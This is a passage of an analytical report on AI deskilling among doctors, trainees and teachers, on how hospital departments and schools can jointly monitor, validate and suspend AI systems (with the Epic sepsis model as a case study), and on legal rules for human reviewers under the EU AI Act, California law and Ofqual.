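| Outcome | Patients with an adenoma or cancer | Patients with an adenoma | Patients with a polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Unaided detection | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | 29.7% before, 30.0% after |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. When the Polish doctors did worse without the software, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. That pattern fits a lapse of attention better than a lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues also favour the explanation that doctors become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without the software they are used to. Three months is also a short time for doctors with 27 years of experience to forget what an adenoma looks like.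 But the Japanese doctors alternated between rooms with and without software for three years, and their attention apparently held up. Unusual patients in the Polish winter would explain the difference between the Polish and Japanese results just as well.

The Norwegian study cannot rule out a small lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after using the software than before, with an uncertainty range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The less experienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and some contributed fewer than 30 colonoscopies to it. Practice should have made them better, so their flat results could mean either that they lost nothing or that the software reduced their improvement.

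None of the three studies had a comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Researchers could create one by randomly assigning doctors, instead of patients, to work with or without it for a year and then testing everyone unaided. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works with and without the software, in random order. Such trials need fewer doctors, but if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, doctors who start with it will carry that loss into their months without it, and the trial will underestimate the loss.

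Real deskilling may also take longer than a few months. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system did not use AI, but they had relied on it for much longer than anyone has yet used software to search for polyps.

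### Trainees who never learn

Trainees are at greater risk than experienced professionals because they can't fall back on years of earlier practice. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) argues that if AI always produces the first list of possible diagnoses, a trainee never practises making one. A few years later, that trainee may be responsible for checking AI's lists.

Some of the clearest evidence comes from outside medicine. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic randomly assigned 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task with or without an AI assistant, then quizzed them on what they had learned. Those who had used the assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others, according to Scientific American. The assistant's users did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most.

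*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which pupils had a similar problem. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of roughly 1,000 high-school pupils unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised maths. These pupils did 48% better than the others in practice, but 17% worse in an exam without GPT-4. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

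Studies of clinical trainees are less alarming, though most are small. *Artificial intelligence-assisted training for proximal caries diagnosis by undergraduate dental students* (Alkattan, Alreshaid and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 82 students to an hour of either ordinary training in finding tooth decay on X-rays or training with AI software that coloured in the suspected decay. On a test without AI the next day, the AI group scored 27.7 out of 60 and the other group 27.4.

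Alkattan and colleagues conclude that AI training did not harm the students' independent judgement. But both groups had scored slightly higher before the training, at 30.0 and 28.8. Neither group measurably improved after an hour of teaching, so the trial could hardly have shown whether AI interferes with learning. The AI group also finished the test three minutes faster. Alkattan and colleagues count this in the software's favour, but the group's lead had been almost as large before the training.

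AI can also teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a trial in which 12 radiology residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with diagnostic software scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught face to face by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. With only 12 residents, one or two quick learners could account for much of the difference. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They still did better than a control group in three assessments without the guidance.

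What the AI does during practice seems to matter more than whether trainees use it. The stitching trainees still had to move the instruments themselves, while the engineers could let the assistant write the code. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarises a randomised study that compared these uses more directly, with 95 undergraduates reviewing construction engineering. Students who used an AI assistant with a structured way of questioning it scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on an unaided test than students who had only lecture slides, while those who used the assistant without that structure gained almost nothing.

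Adam Rodman told The New York Times that some medical schools have considered banning AI in the first years of training (*Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, 2025). The experiments give more support to a narrower rule that students attempt a case before they see the AI's answer. That rule would also be hard to enforce, because students can use a chatbot on their own phones. But schools can hold examinations without AI, which gives students a reason to practise unaided. Most of the experiments lasted hours or weeks, so they cannot show whether trainees catch up later in their years of training.

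The evidence for teachers is more indirect, since these experiments tested learners rather than teachers. A teacher with twenty years' experience could probably still recognise a good essay after a year of automated marking. The teacher would sooner lose knowledge of the current class, such as which pupils keep mistaking a summary for an argument, but reading a few sets of essays would restore it. New teachers who have never planned a lesson or marked a class's work without AI are more like the engineers in the coding trial, because they may lack the skill itself. A school district could test this by having some new teachers, chosen at random, plan and mark without AI for a year. It could then ask all the new teachers to predict which questions their pupils will get wrong and compare the predictions with the results.

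### Keeping skills in use

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. The most common proposal is regular work without AI. In a letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduled periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off.

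The colonoscopy studies give this remedy mixed support. After the software arrived, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it, but their detection rate fell. In Japan, half of the rooms lacked the software, and the detection rate did not fall. If the Polish drop was real, days without AI are not enough to keep doctors attentive, and doctors may also need to know that someone is measuring their unaided work.

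Days without AI also deprive patients of any benefit the AI provides. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in about 8 more patients per 100 while they had the software. If the software caused that difference, these doctors would miss more polyps on the days they practised without it. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they could practise unaided with little or no harm to patients.

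Cognitive forcing, in which professionals answer before seeing the AI's answer, gives them practice on every case without denying anyone the AI's help. Experiments lasting an hour or two cannot show whether it preserves skill over months or years. The method suits scans and essays better than colonoscopy, where the software marks growths while the doctor is still looking. A doctor could examine the bowel once without the software and again with it, but the procedure would take longer and be less pleasant for the patient.

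Simulation puts no patient at risk, and trainers can deliberately include rare cases and AI errors that a doctor might not meet for years. The kidney-stitching study supports simulation as a way to acquire a skill. It is weaker evidence about whether an experienced surgeon who spends one day a year on a simulator will keep skills they no longer use at work.

Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. A hospital needs these measurements to know whether it has a problem, though they do not restore a skill. For an individual doctor, ordinary records accumulate too slowly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 of that doctor's unaided colonoscopies from before the software and another 820 from after it. The Polish doctors averaged 42 each in the three months before the software arrived.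 At that rate, 820 would take almost five years.

A department can detect a general decline by pooling its doctors' results much sooner than it can detect a decline in one doctor. For testing individuals, a fixed set of old cases with known answers works better, because everyone judges the same cases and the set can include plenty of cancers. Radiologists could read 100 such scans a year without software, and teachers could mark 20 essays for which a panel has already agreed the marks. Recorded colonoscopies would test whether a doctor recognises a growth, but not whether the doctor steers the camera well enough to see it.

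### Which skills could professionals give up?

Doctors no longer taste urine to diagnose diabetes, and patients are no worse off for it. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that some of what people call deskilling is "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus more on other parts. When software detects growths in the bowel, for example, a doctor might concentrate on exposing every fold and deciding which growths matter. They compare this with calculators and autopilots. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that pooled research on earlier technologies gives little reason to expect a general loss of skill.

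*Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, an editorial, calls the resemblance between AI and calculators superficial. Unlike a working calculator, a diagnostic system gets some cases wrong and usually gives no sign of which ones, so somebody may still need the old skill to find the errors.

Giving up a skill is safest when the system is more accurate than unaided professionals on rare and difficult cases as well as on average. The Polish software would not have met this standard on that winter's figures, because doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had found alone in the autumn. The work must also be able to wait, or go to someone else, if the system fails. A clinic can postpone a routine colonoscopy for a week, but someone must read a heart trace promptly when a patient has chest pain.

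A skill may also be worth keeping because practising it teaches another. Marking, for example, shows new teachers what pupils misunderstand. Before a school or hospital stops teaching a skill, it should find out what else people learn by practising it.

A hospital that lets its doctors give up a skill can no longer rely on them to check the system that replaced it. It needs another way to catch errors, such as biopsy results, a second system that fails on different cases, or a few specialists who still do the work unaided often enough to stay good at it. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly argue that reallocation becomes unsafe when institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need if the automation is absent, degraded or misleading. For the next twenty years or so, hospitals may preserve these abilities without trying, because many of their senior doctors learned to work before AI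 arrived, but the doctors who replace them will have the same abilities only if someone has made them practise.

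## Can colleagues oversee AI systems together?

Suppose the software that reads a hospital's chest X-rays gets 5% of them wrong, and an update raises that to 10%. A doctor who checks 20 readings a week can now expect two errors a week instead of one. But at the old rate, chance alone produces two or more errors in about one week in four, and at the new rate, the doctor will see one error or none in 39% of weeks. A department that checks 2,000 readings can expect 200 errors instead of 100, and chance would almost never produce 200 errors at the old rate.

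The standard deviation measures how much a count usually varies by chance. For *n* cases with an error rate of *p*, it is √(*n·p*·(1 − *p*)).

| Readings checked | Errors expected at 5% | Errors expected at 10% | Standard deviation at 5% | Increase, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 20 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 200 | 9.7 | 10.3 |

Pooling works even if the doctors miss many errors, as long as they keep missing the same share. If they catch 60%, a doubling of errors raises the department's count from 60 to 120, an increase of nearly eight standard deviations. But if they come to trust the software and catch only 30%, the department will count 60 errors after the update, just as it did before. The department therefore needs doctors to read some cases without seeing the software's output. Two hundred of these cases a month would usually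 be enough to detect a doubling.

A group can also notice what the errors have in common. If ten doctors each see one missed rib fracture in a child, none of them has much reason to suspect a pattern until they compare notes.

A manager could count errors as well as a group of doctors could, but the count depends on doctors reporting honestly. Doctors who distrust their managers may not, like the English hospital doctors who refused to file incident reports. If managers judge doctors by how often they override the software, the doctors may override it less, and the software will look more accurate than it is. Someone with medical expertise also has to decide whether each override was right.

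### From choosing a system to switching it off

Collegial oversight of an AI system is a cycle, because a department that suspends a system then has to decide whether to repair it, replace it or do without it. The table shows who would do each step in a pure hierarchy and in a purely collegial department, though most institutions would mix the two.

| Step | Hierarchical control | Collegial control |
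|---|---|---|
| Selection | Executives choose a product with the IT department | The doctors or teachers who will use it compare products and vote |
| Local validation | A central team or the vendor tests it, and an executive accepts the result | Members of the department test it on their own old cases and discuss its errors |
| Reports of errors and overrides | Staff report to a manager, who sees each person's record | Staff report to a shared log that colleagues review |
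| Case conferences | A quality manager investigates serious incidents | The department regularly discusses cases where people and software disagreed |
| Monitoring for drift | An analyst reports to an executive | A colleague, with a statistician's help, reports to the department |
| Suspension | An executive decides | A senior colleague on duty can stop the system, and the department decides whether to restart it |

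Whoever selects the system has little evidence about whether it helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) looked for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 2025. Only three devices had trials that measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Most buyers must therefore rely on accuracy figures, usually from other hospitals' patients.

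Local validation shows whether those figures hold for the hospital's own patients, but the test needs enough of the right cases. If a department runs 1,000 ordinary scans through the software, ten of them show cancer, and the software finds eight, the true detection rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. If the department instead collects 200 old scans with confirmed cancers and the software finds 160, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. The department also needs plenty of normal scans to estimate how often the software raises false alarms.

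Tests on old cases can't show how software will fit into a working day. According to TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*, the New York hospital group NYU Langone Health first runs new tools in the background for months. It then shows live alerts to a few doctors, such as senior emergency physicians, who judge whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant. A large hierarchy has thus given peers part of the decision about new tools.

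Once everyone is using the system, their disagreements with it can be collected and studied. Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer of Healthdirect Australia, told Pulse+IT that a feedback loop for clinicians' overrides had been one of the most valuable ways of governing its AI triage. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how one English hospital trust studied disagreements between clinicians and fracture-detection software, and used what it learned to write a checklist for later AI projects.

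An override log doesn't record errors that everyone accepted. For software that writes up consultations, *Beyond Time Saved* proposes that clinicians write their own short version of about one note in 20 before looking at the software's. In a department of 20 doctors who each write 100 notes a week, that would give 100 comparisons a week. Case conferences should likewise include some cases in which nobody objected to the output, because otherwise colleagues will discuss only the errors that somebody has already caught.

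An algorithm can also become less accurate after a successful launch. One at the University of Pennsylvania's health system estimated cancer patients' risk of dying and reminded doctors to discuss the patients' wishes with them. A routine check found that during the pandemic it had become seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths, according to KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money*. Ravi Parikh, who led the study of the decline, said the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt such a conversation. An oncologist would have had trouble noticing that a reminder was missing.

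*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital, on one generation of devices or for one group of patients. Suppose 100 of the department's 2,000 X-rays come from a new machine, and the error rate doubles only on those. The department's total rises from 100 errors to 105, so nobody would notice the drift. Counted separately, the new machine's errors rise from five to ten, which looks suspicious. But if the hospital has 20 such machines, there is more than a 40% chance that at least one will show ten or more errors even if the error rate hasn't changed on any of them. The radiographers who work with the new machine may know of a reason to take the figure seriously, such as a changed exposure setting.

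Each update to an AI system also needs a decision about whether to accept it. Researchers at Sweden's Karolinska Institute have developed AEGIS, a framework that applies rules set in advance to each new version of a model. According to Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία*, a new version can be approved, approved with conditions, sent for clinical review or rejected, and a separate alarm covers the version already in use. The rules speed up the easy decisions, but someone still has to write the rules, and a department that leaves this to the vendor gives up much of its control.

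All this monitoring achieves little if the people who find a fault can't stop the system. The clinicians at Bristol had data on their death rates for years before the operations stopped. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* recommends a named clinical owner for each system and an oversight body that includes clinicians, data scientists and legal experts. It also recommends that the hospital keep its own record of which version is running, so that it doesn't depend on the vendor to find out what changed. Having a named owner addresses Weber's complaint that committees obscure responsibility, because one person is accountable if nobody acts on a warning.

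### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals skipped or delayed some of these steps with a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, the country's leading supplier of electronic patient records, released it in 2018. The model gave each patient a regularly updated risk score inside the records software the hospital already used.

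In a study published three years later, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms.

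Among 100 such patients, about seven would develop sepsis and the model would miss about five of them. A doctor treating one of those five could easily have thought the missing alert was just bad luck.

Epic disputed the findings. One of the Michigan researchers said Epic's own analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful (quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the model could get credit for predicting something the doctor had noticed first. A committee that looked only at Epic's accuracy figure could not have seen either problem.

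Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version outperformed the first at every site, but its results varied a lot. To compare the sites, the researchers found the score that would flag 60% of the patients with sepsis at each one.

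| Health system | AUC | Score needed to flag 60% of sepsis patients | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan had copied MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients. Although the model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, four in five of the patients it flagged there did not have sepsis, because sepsis was rarer there. The model also needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the sepsis criteria in that hour but had no blood count, so the researchers had to leave them out. A hospital could not have learned all this from a single accuracy figure supplied by the vendor.

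Even the second validation may overstate the model's performance. The researchers identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place the orders that then count as evidence of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change after the launch, which suggests that the effect was small. Still, this risk is a good reason to run a system silently before anyone acts on it. The study also did not test whether the alerts saved lives.

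The people who exposed the model's weaknesses were largely doctors and data specialists at the hospitals using it. This was horizontal collegiality, and it may have contributed to a better product. But the reviewers had no power over other hospitals. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

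### What hospital committees do

Three-quarters of American hospitals that use predictive AI make more than one party responsible for evaluating it, according to a 2024 survey reported by ONC, the federal health-technology office. A committee or task force for predictive AI was responsible at 66% of these hospitals, department heads at 60% and a designated senior executive at 55%. Hospitals have thus combined committees with hierarchy, but the figures do not cover how many committee members treat patients or whether a committee can switch a model off.

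Sharing responsibility this widely can again leave nobody in charge. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where an institution has not clearly assigned the duties of buying, validating, monitoring and correcting an AI system. The Epic model is one of her examples. Four responsible parties might check one another's work, or each might assume that another has done it.

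In the survey, about 82% of the hospitals had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 79% had evaluated or monitored some after launch. The shares that had done so for all or most models were 71% and 58%. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, usually through the chief information officer, and about half of the hospitals contacted did not reply. A hospital may also count reading the vendor's test results as an evaluation. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a study in which only 44% of hospitals had checked for bias locally. For AI that reads medical images, Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) found little comprehensive piloting or monitoring in 2022.

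*Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes three arrangements that researchers found through interviews at university hospitals. Some hospitals had thorough procedures for reviewing AI, and others were adapting the procedures they used for older software. In the rest, one person decided whether to introduce a model, without consistent requirements for testing it. This last arrangement is neither collegial nor bureaucratic in Weber's sense, because neither colleagues nor rules limit the person who decides. The researchers also found that vendors of medical records software significantly influenced how hospitals governed AI.

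Clinicians' involvement may fade once a system is running. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review or its researchers, so readers can't check how the researchers chose the studies or what they counted as formal oversight. The finding also doesn't establish the title's claim that oversight ends, because a hospital may discuss its AI errors every month without mentioning this in a paper about how well the software works.

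### Bargaining over AI in schools

Teachers seldom have even an advisory committee of this kind, and few have any formal say in what software their school buys. But many belong to a union with the legal right to negotiate over working conditions, so union contracts could give American teachers some of the control over AI that doctors sometimes get through their departments.

The teachers' union in St. Paul, Minnesota, recently added language on AI to its contract. According to *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (Sparks, 2026), the union's president, Leah Van Dassor, welcomed AI that makes the job faster, provided that people still make "the deep decisions". How well a contract can protect those decisions depends on how specific it is. A clause that only keeps a teacher responsible for final grades would still allow a school to give that teacher 150 machine-marked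 essays to approve in an hour. Teachers' discretion would be much better protected if the clause also guaranteed time for marking, or let the English department reject the software after a trial.

The Massachusetts Teachers Association, which has 117,000 members, wants to keep AI out of public education until people understand its risks. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* gives local unions sample letters, resolutions and model contract language for teachers, support staff and college employees. The toolkit also includes the demands of a local union in Somerville, which wants an immediate pause on generative AI and AI agents until the two sides agree on contract terms. The Somerville union also demands protection for teachers' autonomy, work and data, and a selection policy that involves everyone affected and admits only products that have passed rigorous tests.

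The sample information request may be the most useful part. It cites the state's bargaining law and asks the district for its AI policies and a list of every AI program it uses or has decided to use, including each program's name and version, the work it does and the data it collects. Teachers need much of this information to notice drift, since they can't connect a change in marks to an update they never heard about. Houston's teachers had to sue over scores they couldn't check, and Texas law does not let school districts bargain collectively with teachers.

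Bargaining is still a limited substitute for collegial authority. Colleagues at a marking meeting have authority because they know what a good essay looks like, while union negotiators have it because they represent employees. Contracts usually last a few years, but a vendor may change its model several times in a term. Unions also have to protect jobs, and Somerville's list of dangers includes the loss of union work. A union might therefore oppose a program that helps pupils but needs fewer staff. The best use of a contract may be to set up a committee of teachers that can test and suspend AI systems between negotiations, and to guarantee its members time for the work.

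The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a national union with 1.8 million members, has also worked with AI companies. In 2025 it joined Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and others in creating the National Academy for AI Instruction, a five-year, $23 million project to train teachers. The companies' money creates a conflict of interest, because the companies gain if teachers learn to use AI in class, while the union is supposed to help teachers decide whether to use it. Training can favour the companies even if no one alters a lesson, for instance if it covers ten ways to use a chatbot but doesn't cover when a class would do better without one.

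AFT president Randi Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had kept their promise not to influence the curriculum but had been slower to fully accept the academy's standards for safety, privacy and data security, because that would require changing their products. The money doesn't seem to have stopped the union from criticizing the companies. At the same event, Weingarten proposed a tax on big technology companies and a ban in elementary schools on AI that pupils use directly, such as digital tutors. The AFT also asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI companies, which suggests that it accepts part of the criticism. Its experience shows that working with AI companies gives a union little control when those companies can decline to change their products.

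### Slowness, self-interest and missing data

Weber's complaint that collegial bodies are slow is serious when software may handle hundreds of patients before the next monthly meeting. A hospital can reduce the delay by letting one senior doctor suspend a system at once and having the department decide later whether to restart it. But suspension can do harm. In Sweden's MASAI trial, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading did. A programme screening 5,000 women a month would therefore find about seven fewer cancers in a month without the software, and would need many more radiologists' hours. The department should decide in advance how bad the figures must be before anyone switches the system off.

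Doctors and teachers also have an interest in finding fault with software that might replace them, and less interest in counting their own mistakes. The department could give an outside expert a random sample of decisions without revealing which ones the software made. This would show when colleagues hold the software to a stricter standard than they apply to one another. Managers have a financial interest too, since admitting that a system has failed may mean admitting that they wasted money on it. A committee that includes doctors, managers and an outsider has a better chance of hearing about both the software's failures and the staff's mistakes.

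The lack of technical skill is harder to deal with. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, analysed the second Epic model in two ways, using 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they judged each patient by the highest score before any sepsis began, but 0.62 when they judged every score separately. If the model updates its score every 15 minutes, a patient who stays for two weeks gets more than 1,300 scores, and one high score may mean little. The second figure is a better guide to how far to trust the score on the screen now, but a committee without a statistician might see only the first.

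Few hospitals have the necessary expertise. Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, said he did not believe a single American health system could validate an AI algorithm in clinical use, according to KFF Health News. His claim was too sweeping, given what the four health systems did with the Epic model, but those are large institutions with research staff. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that hospitals seldom require the people who govern AI to have any competence in it. Experts also lack settled methods. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a review of 39 sources, found only one guideline, which gave limited advice on what to measure and how.

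Managers usually lack these skills too, so this is a better reason to hire a statistician than to take decisions away from colleagues. Small hospitals could share a statistician. The four health systems that tested Epic's second model used the same method and pooled their results without exchanging patient data, and a professional society could organise similar testing for 50 small hospitals. The work still takes doctors' time. The legal scholar Nicholson Price warns that rushed clinicians have little room for careful oversight, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He wants hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited roles, supported by training and continuing monitoring.

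Even a skilled committee needs the vendor to report changes to the model and to supply the scores of patients the model did not flag. Without those scores, the committee can count false alarms but can't tell whether a lower threshold would have caught the missed cases. Hospitals have the most power to demand this information before they sign a contract, and managers usually sign it. Their choice may be narrow, because many models come from the company that already supplies the hospital's records. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI had models from their records supplier in 2025. Collegial oversight therefore depends on managers being willing to negotiate for the data, and on enough hospitals asking for it.

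The surveys and interviews about hospital AI committees describe who is in charge, but they don't compare how well colleagues and managers oversee AI. The evidence for collegial oversight of AI is therefore indirect, coming from the advantage of pooling cases, studies of peer review in other kinds of work, and examples such as the Epic model. A hospital group could compare the two by randomly assigning each department either a committee of colleagues or a manager to oversee its software, with the same data and paid hours. Researchers could then put a fault into a test copy of the software that isn't used to treat patients, and count how many days each department takes to notice it and ask for the system to be switched off.

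## What do law and professional rules ask of the human reviewer?

The law can require a hospital or school to give reviewers support that its managers might not offer. A rule could require a named person to answer for each decision, or a competent reviewer with enough time and the authority to override the system. It could also require proof that the review catches errors.

Some of these demands cost much more to meet than others. Suppose a hospital has one doctor sign 400 AI-written scan reports in an eight-hour day, or one every 72 seconds. A rule that required only a named, licensed doctor with the right to reject any report would change nothing, because the hospital already has one. The hospital would have to hire more doctors if the rule also required enough time for each report. If the rule required proof that the review works, the hospital would have to plant errors in the reports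 and count how many the doctors found.

### Europe's AI Act

The main duties in the European Union's AI Act concern systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to enable the people who oversee the system to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias.

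A hospital or school that uses an AI system is its deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if there is reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

"Support" could include time, but neither article sets a minimum, and Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A regulator could argue that 72 seconds per report is too little support, and the hospital could answer that staffing is its own decision.

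The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for the police and border control. This resembles the double reading of mammograms, but the Act doesn't require two reviewers for scans or exam scripts.

Requiring awareness of automation bias may achieve little, since the doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still followed a chatbot's planted errors. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the duty is also hard to enforce. They add that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address how the system's design and the work setting cause the bias. A provider can put a warning in the manual but cannot stop a hospital from doubling a radiologist's workload.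 *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective.

In schools, the duties depend on how a system's output is used. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* classes software that proposes marks as high-risk if the marks count towards a final evaluation. A learning assistant is also high-risk if teachers use its reports to decide grades, but a tool that only corrects pupils' pronunciation is not. By these examples, Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to many tutoring programs, even though teachers find live tutoring harder to check than marks.

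The Commission also exempts a tool that searches teachers' past marking for unusual patterns, provided a person investigates what it flags. A head teacher could therefore use AI to check a department's marking without having to meet these duties. The duties would apply if the head used it to evaluate the teachers, because the Act separately classes monitoring workers' performance as high-risk.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and an outside body has to assess that device. This covers most diagnostic AI.

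None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for listed uses, including admissions and marking, apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The medical duties may be reduced before then. Taylor Wessing reports that the amendment was to let the Commission limit requirements that duplicate the rules on devices, and that a separate proposal would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

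State schools will have one duty that hospitals using diagnostic software will not. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the amended law, public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before they first use a system on the Act's list. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, and the school must report the results to the regulator. But a school can describe its oversight in detail without knowing how many wrong marks its teachers would catch.

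### California's insurers and England's examiners

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, specifies who must decide when health insurers review whether care is medically necessary. Software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

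An insurer that refuses care must also give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The doctor can then call and ask for the reasons, which makes the rule harder to satisfy with just a signature.

The law requires insurers to review their software's performance periodically and lets the state inspect it, but it doesn't require anyone to measure how well human reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Insurers must usually decide within five business days, or 72 hours in urgent cases, which pushes reviewers to work faster, and the law sets no minimum time for a review. If software picked out cases to refuse and a doctor denied each one after a minute's reading, the insurer could say that a doctor had decided. Patients could reply that the software had supplanted the doctor's decision, which the law also forbids. This is the central dispute in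 the nH Predict lawsuit.

According to the California State Senate, the California Medical Association, which represents about 50,000 doctors, sponsored the bill. Doctors benefit from a law that reserves these decisions for clinicians, but patients do too if clinicians read their records properly.

England's exams regulator, Ofqual, forbids using AI as the only marker. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as a person who judges work against criteria, so software cannot be one. The rule also covers work that schools and colleges mark themselves.

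Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) lists possible bias and pupils' right to challenge a mark among the reasons for the ban. A pupil will find it hard to argue for 15 points if the AI system cannot reliably explain why it awarded 12. However, a human examiner could re-mark any script that a pupil challenged, which weakens this argument for the ban. Ofqual sees promise in using AI to check human marking and train new markers, but considers it "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking.

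New Zealand's writing test would break Ofqual's rule because no person marks most of the scripts. An independent review judged the software fit for use, but it covered short pieces of writing with a pass-or-fail result, while Ofqual also regulates A-level essays. BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* reports that Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 without changing its regulatory approach. The industry wants to move faster, and the e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that the question is no longer whether AI has a place in assessment but how to adopt it responsibly and at scale.

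A ban on using AI as the *sole* marker does not specify how much of the marking a person must do. A teacher who sees a suggested mark of 12 and clicks "accept" has taken part in the marking. Examiners who can see an earlier mark also tend to stay close to it.

| Demand | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | California's insurer law | Ofqual's rule on AI marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | The deployer assigns people to oversight but need not give their names to patients or pupils | The treating doctor gets a name and direct number with every refusal | A person must take part, but the rule does not require a name |
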